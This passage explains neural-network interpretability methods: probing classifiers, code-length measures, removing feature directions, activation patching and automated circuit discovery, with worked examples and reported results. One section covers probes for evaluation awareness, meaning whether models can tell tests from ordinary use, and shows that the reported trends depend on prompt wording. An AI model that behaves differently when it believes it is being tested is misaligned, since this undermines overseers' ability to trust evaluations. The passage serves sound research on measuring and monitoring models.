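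Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use mathematics problems to explain the difference between information being present and being easy to extract. A problem with one correct answer already determines that answer, so in the strict sense processing cannot add information about it, but processing can make the answer easier to extract. One measure of this, called usable information or $\mathcal{V}$-information, counts only what a specified family of classifiers can extract, so it can increase from one layer to the next. The restriction on the classifier is therefore part of the question. An investigator might ask how much information a linear classifier can extract, without claiming that the rest is absent.

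### Measuring the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily a feature's labels can be extracted from a network's activations. They imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the shorter the message can be.

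In the version that is simplest to compute, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\ \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

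where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$, and $p_{j-1}$ is the probability given by the classifier trained on all the blocks before it.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent in two blocks. Sending the first 100 takes 100 bits. If a classifier trained on those labels gives every correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, the other 900 take about 290 bits, for a total of 390. If that probability is only 0.55, they take about 776 bits, for a total of 876. The totals for two properties could differ this much even if classifiers trained on all the data would be equally accurate on both.

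The other version counts the cost of describing the classifier itself:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance (not the penalty used earlier), $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $p_\theta$ is the probability given by a classifier with weights $\theta$ drawn from $\beta$. The first term grows as the classifier needs more precise or unusual weights, and the second is the length of the code for the labels. The two versions gave similar results.

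Voita and Titov applied the measure to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a classifier with two large hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the block-by-block version, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

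For the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random labels than on the real ones, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Across ten classifier settings for that layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking of the two tasks in eight, while code length gave the right one in all ten. Using code length removes much of the need to search for a suitably selective classifier, although the result still depends on the kind of classifier and the dataset.

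By code length, the first layer represents parts of speech better than the second, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favoured the second. Random labels are harder to learn from the second layer by either measure, but only selectivity treats that as an advantage. An investigator ranking layers has to decide whether it should count as one.

### When the prompt decides the result

All of these measures take the dataset as given. But in language models, investigators often write the prompts meant to elicit a feature, and different wording can change the result. Noël (2026) showed this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported that this signal was stronger in larger models, while Manek reported the opposite trend.

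The method in dispute is even simpler than logistic regression. The investigator averages the activations for prompts that announce a test, does the same for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{use}}$$

The score for a new input is how far its activation lies along $d$. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Noël used the same task text in every prompt and the same 400 items for scoring. For each pair, Noël measured how well the direction separated those items in four models of different sizes from the same family.

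The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair, but −0.82 with another that had the same announcement of a test and different wording for ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one, so the wording alone could reproduce either published trend. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Two other model families also showed trends in both directions, but the size of the effects varied, so the 0.8% figure may not hold for other models.

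Collecting more test items would barely have helped, because the models' ranking changed with the prompts. Noël estimates that comparing models would take about nine pairs of prompts, even if the models really differ by as much as their published scores do. Investigators should vary both sides of the contrast and report the score for every pair.

Another problem is that the scoring items labelled as tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use were real user requests. A classifier that used only which words each item contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also recomputed Manek's directions after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of prompts. The resulting directions should carry no information about the feature, but they still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. This is partly because the method reports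 the best score across all layers and both signs of the direction, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well. The published scores are therefore weak evidence about whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### Shortcuts in position and class balance

A probing classifier can take a shortcut, just as the network can. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting only an activation's position in the chain, not whether that particular activation would work.

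They adapted the control task to check whether position explained the result. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label, so the classifier could succeed only by recognising positions. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link between a label and its individual activation. For the model with the average AUROC of 0.84, the controls averaged 0.62 and 0.55. The classifier could therefore read position from the activations, but position couldn't account for most of the result.

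Mendi and Bent's dataset was more lopsided. Their model read a group conversation and decided whether to speak, which was appropriate in only about 13% of cases. Always predicting silence would have been about 87% accurate, so they used AUROC. The examples that called for speaking were based on specially constructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones were ordinary conversation. A classifier could have learned to tell these sources apart instead of detecting the decision, so they repeated the test within each type of scenario, where the texts were more alike.

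They also trained a classifier on the words of the input alone, which predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.631. Before the model began its written reasoning, the activations did hardly better, at 0.664. They predicted the decision about as poorly as the text did until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 by the end. This is good evidence that the decision became readable from the activations late, but the high final score should be interpreted with care, because by then the activations may carry information from the reasoning the model has just written.

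Training classifiers on shuffled labels can show that the chance score is higher than expected. When Mendi and Bent trained classifiers to recognise five types of scenario, guessing should have given a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each type) of 20%, but classifiers trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. With the real labels, the score before reasoning was clearly higher, at 50.6%. A score of 28% would not have been evidence that the activations carried the scenario type, even though it is above 20%.

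### What a positive and a negative result license

A positive result shows that a classifier of a given kind can recover the property from a given layer and position, for inputs like those tested. The classifier may fail on other inputs. One that Mendi and Bent trained on short, reconstructed conversations performed near chance on complete ones, even though new classifiers trained on complete conversations found broadly the same pattern. A positive result also does not show that the network uses the property, since networks can encode properties that do not help with their task.

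The classifier's weights may not point along the feature's direction either, because they also have to cancel out irrelevant variation. This matters to anyone who wants to remove the feature's direction and see what changes. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights with the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and found that they pointed in quite different directions. The difference between the averages was also much more stable when the training questions changed.

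A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the property may be present in a form that the classifier can't extract. Hewitt and Liang trained classifiers to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A simple classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. The larger classifier was also better at memorising, but they still concluded that the simple one couldn't extract some of the information about sentence structure.

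The weakest of Mehrafarin and Konstas's classifiers, for questions about causes, had an AUROC of 0.52. They then built a separate direction for each question from the activations that had worked and those that had failed. When they turned the model's activation towards that direction, the model answered 86% of those questions correctly. This was not a fair test of the model's ability, because they needed the right answers to build the directions. But it does show that activations can hold useful information about individual questions even when a single classifier fails across all of them.

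A negative result is more convincing if the same method succeeds where the feature should be present. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a second version of their model to decide immediately, without any written reasoning, and its activations at the same point in the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997. The method could therefore detect a decision at that point, which makes the 0.664 for the reasoning version more informative. However, on complete conversations they found a modest early signal beyond what the text predicted, so the negative result holds only for the shorter conversations.

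## Testing whether the network uses the feature

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties they do not need. They trained networks on a task where a chosen property could not help, then looked for that property in the activations.

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the answers. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the same number of ordinary examples. They then trained a probing classifier on each network's activations to tell past from present tense in a separate set of sentences. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the classifier's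 scores for one of the four network designs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, this design's tense score on the full task fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant during training made almost no difference.

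In another experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, an artificial task. An irrelevant "c" was inserted into half of the strings at random. A classifier could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less well in smaller networks.

### Removing one direction

The simplest way to test whether the network uses a feature is to remove the direction that the probing classifier found. If $\hat{w}$ is the classifier's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

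$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The classifier for Hebrew in the toy layer had weights of 5 and 5, so $\hat{w}$ is about (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction amounts to subtracting the average of the two activations from each of them:

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal prose | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| DNA sequence | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Hebrew | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.2, 0.2) |

The three activations now lie on a line with Hebrew between the other two, so no linear classifier can separate Hebrew from both. If the network could no longer continue a Hebrew sentence, it might have been using the Hebrew feature, but the failure could have other causes. The removal also changed the activations for legal prose and DNA, and damage to those could affect the output. It produced negative values, which neither neuron had before, and later layers might respond to them in unusual ways. A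 nonlinear classifier can still recognise Hebrew, because both of Hebrew's values are close to zero.

Researchers remove a random direction to check whether any change of this size would do the same damage. This may be too weak a test if the activations hardly vary along that direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) therefore also removed random directions with about the same variance as the classifier's. This barely reduced accuracy, so the amount of variance lost does not explain the cases where removing the classifier's direction did harm.

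Jiang's main objection to the method is that removing one direction usually leaves the feature in place. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the classifier reads the first copy. Removing the classifier's direction leaves $(0, y)$. That classifier then fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second. The feature is still available in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

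The test for this problem is to train a new classifier on the altered activations. Jiang ran it on small networks of five designs: a transformer (the design behind most language models), two versions of Mamba, an LSTM and a GRU. Each design learned three tasks:

- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Permutation:** the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects.
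- **Brackets:** how many brackets are currently open.

With four training runs for each combination of design and task, there were 60 networks. After Jiang removed one direction, the retrained classifier was within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of them. On the bracket task, removal could cost a network nearly a third of its accuracy while the retrained classifier still read the answer perfectly. On parity and permutation, the reported cost was between 0% and 4.9%, which would usually count as evidence that the network did not use the feature. (A separate comparison in the paper gives much larger costs on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

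If removing a direction causes a large drop in performance and removing random directions does not, that is evidence that the output depends on the removed direction. But it doesn't show that the network needs the feature, and a small drop doesn't show that the network can work without it.

The layer where a classifier scores best may also be the wrong place to intervene. In a larger, pretrained Mamba model, the classifier for open brackets was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there eliminated only 0.7% of the model's accuracy above chance. Four layers earlier, the same intervention eliminated 46.3%.

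### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to remove the whole feature. They trained a linear classifier to predict the feature from the network's activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the rest of the network and measured the change in its output.

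They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which normally identified the word at each position with about 94% accuracy when the word was visible in the input:

| Property removed | Classifier's accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
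| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties, the classifier's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property harmed the predictions.

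The result for grammatical relations is weak, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys most of the activation. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained the layers after the removal. If only the labels were missing, accuracy should recover. It reached 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure must have removed other useful information too. Retraining alone adds 3 or 4 points, which makes full recovery slightly too easy to reach.

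An average can also hide which outputs depend on the feature. In a version where BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the 12 tags reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but reduced its accuracy on verbs only from 47% to 35%.

The findings apply only to the layer where the researchers removed the information. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did affect its prediction of hidden words. Later layers can also rebuild removed information, because the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can read. When the researchers removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, classifiers on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

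Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments and found that the random control can reverse the conclusion. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy was 14.6% after their run of the procedure removed 765 directions, but only 4.9% after they removed 765 random directions. Removing random directions also lowered accuracy more for grammatical relations.

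The next test used mean projection, which removes one direction per label, calculated as the average activation for that label minus the average for all the others. Removing only 45 directions this way made the part-of-speech tags almost unreadable. BERT's accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. LEACE, a more mathematically rigorous method, gave similar results. BERT's last layer therefore seems to use part of speech, but much of the damage in the original experiment came from losing other information. Mean projection is the easier method to run, but it still needs the controls because a few extreme activations can distort the averages.

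### What full removal changed in *Refit the Probe*

Jiang applied repeated projection to the same small networks, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in a layer. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each design lost, followed by the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The bracket column uses only 32 directions, because removing 100 random ones was already very damaging on that task.

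| Design | Parity | Permutation | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% / 0.1% | 96.8% / 3.9% | 82.9% / 3.8% |
| Mamba | 46.4% / 0.0% | 97.4% / 1.0% | 56.4% / 3.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 2.1% | 67.2% / 1.0% |
| LSTM | 96.5% / 0.0% | 92.5% / 0.0% | 57.1% / 28.1% |
| GRU | 77.9% / 2.4% | 85.3% / 2.8% | 72.6% / 14.0% |

On parity and permutation, the networks depended heavily on directions containing features that had looked irrelevant when Jiang removed one direction. The random control worked much better than it had for BERT, except for the LSTM and GRU on brackets.

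The removal was often incomplete. After Jiang removed 100 directions from the LSTM's activations, a new classifier could still read parity from them with 86% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The collapse in the network's performance therefore shows that it relied on the removed directions, but not that it failed because parity was unreadable. Comparison with random directions also can't rule out the loss of other information that overlaps with the feature. Elazar and colleagues' test with restored labels was meant to address this.

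Mamba's average on parity obscures one training run in which removing 23 directions lowered a new classifier's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. This was the only case in which removal succeeded and the output stayed the same, so it is the study's best evidence that a network did not need a linearly readable feature at a particular layer.

Jiang found similar effects on parity in two larger pretrained models. Removing up to 256 of 768 dimensions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. On brackets, removing random directions eliminated 42% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy, so that result is much less clear. Across both models and tasks, only 4 of 16 runs made the feature unreadable within the 256-dimension limit, and results varied widely between runs.

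### Swapping in another activation

Instead of removing a feature, an investigator can change its value and see whether the output changes accordingly. Activation patching does this by running the network on a source input and a base input that differ in the property, copying an activation from the source run into the base run, and letting the base run continue. A common measure of success is

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{base}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{base}}}$$

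where $\ell$ is the network's score for the source input's answer. If that score is 2 in the base run, 10 in the source run and 9.8 after the swap, recovery is 97.5%. This was Jiang's average for parity at the second-to-last layer of the pretrained Mamba model.

Copying a whole activation shows that it contains enough to determine the answer, but not which feature is responsible, because everything else that differs between the two inputs comes with it. A narrower test copies only the component along one direction $v$ of length 1:

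$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used this test on the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and swapped one direction between two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. The model's predicted decade for the first person should then move towards the 1980s.

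A direction from ordinary linear regression fitted people's birth years best, but swapping it left the squared error between the predicted decade and the source's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, fitted the years less well but reduced the swap error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for successful swaps, reduced it to 6.4.

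The formula for the regression weights explains the difference. If the activations are expressed along uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1, while another has a covariance of 0.01, perhaps by chance, and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 1 and 100, so the second dominates. Swapping along it does almost nothing, because the activations hardly vary in that direction. With $\lambda/n$ set to 0.1, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.10.

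A failed swap may therefore reflect how the investigator trained the classifier. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes swaps work best. They chose theirs using the same data on which they report results, so the 7.1 may be slightly optimistic.

Changing a single direction can also be too narrow a test. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in a model's written reasoning and trained classifiers to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow each error. Adding a classifier's direction to the activations in 11,556 generated answers did not change how the model handled the error. Using eight directions changed the outcome in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the error.

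Intervening on more directions won't always show whether the network uses a feature. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends trying several directions when one has no effect. But in a model called BAGEL, removing 16 directions had no effect specific to spatial information, even though a classifier could read that information. The paper suggests that the spatial information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

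### Checking that the activation is still normal

Even a successful swap can mislead if it creates an activation that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They found that several common methods create activations outside the normal range.

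Some departures from the network's usual activations are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs, and this can even produce the answer the investigator expected.

One possible check is to measure how far the altered activation is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with the Mahalanobis distance,

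$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the altered activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal ones. By default, it flags any distance above 2. It then classifies the departure as harmful if the intervention's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from normal activations can identify swaps that work for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test but could become active after an intervention. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful swap had depended on it. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so swaps that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations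 than genuine swaps were. Mahalanobis distance did better in some models and worse in others.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each swap while keeping every later neuron within the range it had on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but in the three larger models the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when only the combination of values was unusual.

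Searching for the direction that gives the most successful swaps makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range accounted for 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successful swaps. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful swaps. The low figures suggest that out-of-range neurons account for few successful swaps in those models, but the check could have missed pathways that kept every neuron within its range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% in one test, where the search could not use the direction that normally carried the feature.

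### Reading the combinations

The table assumes that "changed" means changed more than with matched random directions, and that the altered activations have passed a range check.

| Can a classifier read the feature? | Can a retrained classifier read it after removal? | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Changed | The output depends on the removed directions, but the network may not need the feature. |
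| Yes | Yes | Unchanged | The network may be using what remains of the feature, or not using it at all. |
| Yes | No | Changed | The network probably needs the feature at this layer, if restoring the labels repairs the damage. |
| Yes | No | Unchanged | The network doesn't need the feature in linear form at this layer. |
| No | Not applicable | Changed by a swap | The activation matters, perhaps through a form of the feature that the classifier can't read. |
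| No | Not applicable | Unchanged by a swap | There is no evidence of use at this layer. |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, but it isn't conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may have a backup route that takes over when the usual one fails, and the feature might also remain in nonlinear form.

Researchers disagree about the last two rows. Elazar and colleagues argue that a network cannot use information if a classifier does no better than chance at reading it. This is too strong, because Mehrafarin and Konstas got a model to answer most questions in a set correctly by changing its activations, even though their classifier for those questions was close to chance. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read from a model's activations which of the routes it had not chosen would have continued further. The classifier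 was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the method had passed tests on information known to be present. Sion concludes only that this method failed on these tasks, and leaves open whether the model represents the routes in some other way.

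## Tracing the steps of a decision automatically

Patching an activation can show that the output depends on a feature at one layer, but not how the network computed that feature or what later layers do with it. To find the sequence of steps, researchers treat the network as a graph and search for the circuit that produces one behaviour.

In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLPs, which process the information at each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so it connects to every component in later layers. Investigators check a candidate circuit by disabling the rest of the graph and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

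The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of the classes, name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one.

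### Testing each connection

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated much of this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, still needs a person to set it up:

1. Collect prompts that elicit the behaviour.
2. Pair each one with a contrasting prompt that doesn't. For IOI, the contrasting prompts mention three different people, so no name is repeated and there is no right answer.
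3. Decide how finely to divide the network, for example into heads and MLPs or into single neurons.
4. Choose an output measure and a threshold $\tau$.

The program then works back from the output towards the input. At each node, it disables the incoming connections one at a time, by replacing each one's value with the value it carried on the contrasting prompt. If this changes the output by less than the threshold, the program removes the connection permanently and continues with the smaller graph.

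The usual output measure is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model $G$ and those of the remaining graph $H$:

$$D(G \Vert H) = \sum_y p_G(y) \log \frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}$$

If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, while the remaining graph gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. ACDC removes a connection if

$$D(G \Vert H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \Vert H) < \tau$$

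where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the graph without that connection.

Take an invented network with two heads, A and B, and five connections. With a threshold of 0.1, the search might go like this:

| Connection tested | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Remove |
| A → B | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 | Keep |
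| Input → B | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Remove |
| Input → A | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Keep |

The circuit is input → A → B → output, and its divergence from the full model is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.04, the circuit would also have included the connection from the input to B. The threshold limits how much the divergence can rise at each step but not in total, so many small increases can add up in a large network.

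Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which belonged to the circuit researchers had already found by hand.

### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC runs the model again for every connection it tests, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection that carries $e$ on the original prompt and $e'$ on the contrasting one, the estimated change in the output measure $L$ is

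$$\hat{\Delta} = (e' - e) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

The investigator ranks the connections by the size of $\hat{\Delta}$ and keeps the highest.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from $e$ to $e'$. Suppose $L = 3 \times \max(0, e)$. If $e$ changes from 1 to −2, the true change in $L$ is −3, but the gradient at 1 is 3, so the estimate is −9. If $e$ changes from −2 to 1, the true change is 3, but the gradient at −2 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the connection looks irrelevant. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components in this way.

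KL divergence can't serve as the output measure here because it is at its minimum, zero, for the intact model, so its gradient there is zero for every connection. Researchers instead use a measure such as the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. But on two of three tasks, attribution patching was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, so a ranking can evidently be useful even when the individual estimates are poor. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most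 connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

A technique called integrated gradients can improve the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. In the example where $e$ goes from −2 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first two-thirds of the way and 3 for the last third. The average is 1, and multiplying it by the distance $e$ moves, which is 3, gives the correct change of 3.

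Another way is to add a term for how the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\delta = e' - e$ and $H$ is here the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. If $L = e^2$ and $e$ goes from 3 to 1, the true change is −8. The simple estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12, and the extra term adds 4, which makes it exact. The size of the extra term relative to the simple estimate, here 4/12, also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting components for which it exceeds 0.3.

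On IOI in GPT-2, one correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. One head that recognises repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. But in another model, a single correction raised the error on IOI from 22% to 47%, and on factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, even five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

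### Graphs of learned features

A circuit made of heads and MLPs shows which components matter, but each component may handle many features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its graphs from learned features. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its own input. The transcoder uses a few active latents at a time, and each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

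Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a single prompt, the method holds fixed where each attention head looks and how strongly each layer rescales its input. The effect of one latent on another is then linear, so the input to a latent $t$ is, apart from a constant, a sum of separate contributions:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight from $s$ to $t$. An attribution graph shows the larger contributions, from the words of the prompt through the latents to the predicted next token.

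The transcoder does not predict the MLP outputs perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes that supply the difference. Suppose a latent's input is 6, of which 3 comes from other latents, 1 from a word in the prompt and 2 from an error node. A third of the input then comes from something the transcoder failed to capture. The graph shows what that error affects but not what caused it, so any chain of steps that leads back to an error node stops there.

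These errors can be substantial. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of reading notes on the paper, the replacement model with the largest transcoder had the same top prediction as the original model on only 50% of prompts. The graph also holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another. Anthropic, which released tools for making these graphs in 2025, says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

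An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the model processes one prompt. The released software library *circuit-tracer* lets investigators test it by setting latents to new values and checking whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts.

### Recovering known circuits

On IOI, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It missed the negative name movers, which push the model away from the right answer. With a much lower threshold, it found some of these, but the graph then had 443 connections and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented.

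Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated connections in the circuits found by hand from all others. The AUROC was 0.87 for IOI, 0.85 for the task about years and 0.98 for Python documentation.

These scores treat the hand-found circuit as correct, which it may not be. For the documentation task, Conmy and colleagues compared several circuits by how well they reproduced the model's behaviour:

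| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found, main connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found, all connections between its heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The two small circuits closely resemble each other, but on average both score a wrong answer above the correct one. ACDC's larger circuit matches the model much better than the larger hand-found one and has about half as many connections. Agreement with human researchers is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is faithful, and disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the program's result is wrong.

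Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by scoring circuits against the model itself. Their measure of faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full network $N$ or the network with everything disabled, $\varnothing$. If these are 3, 4 and −2, then $f$ = 5/6, or 0.83. They computed $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and took the area between the resulting curve and 1. A score of 0 means that the circuit matches the model at every size.

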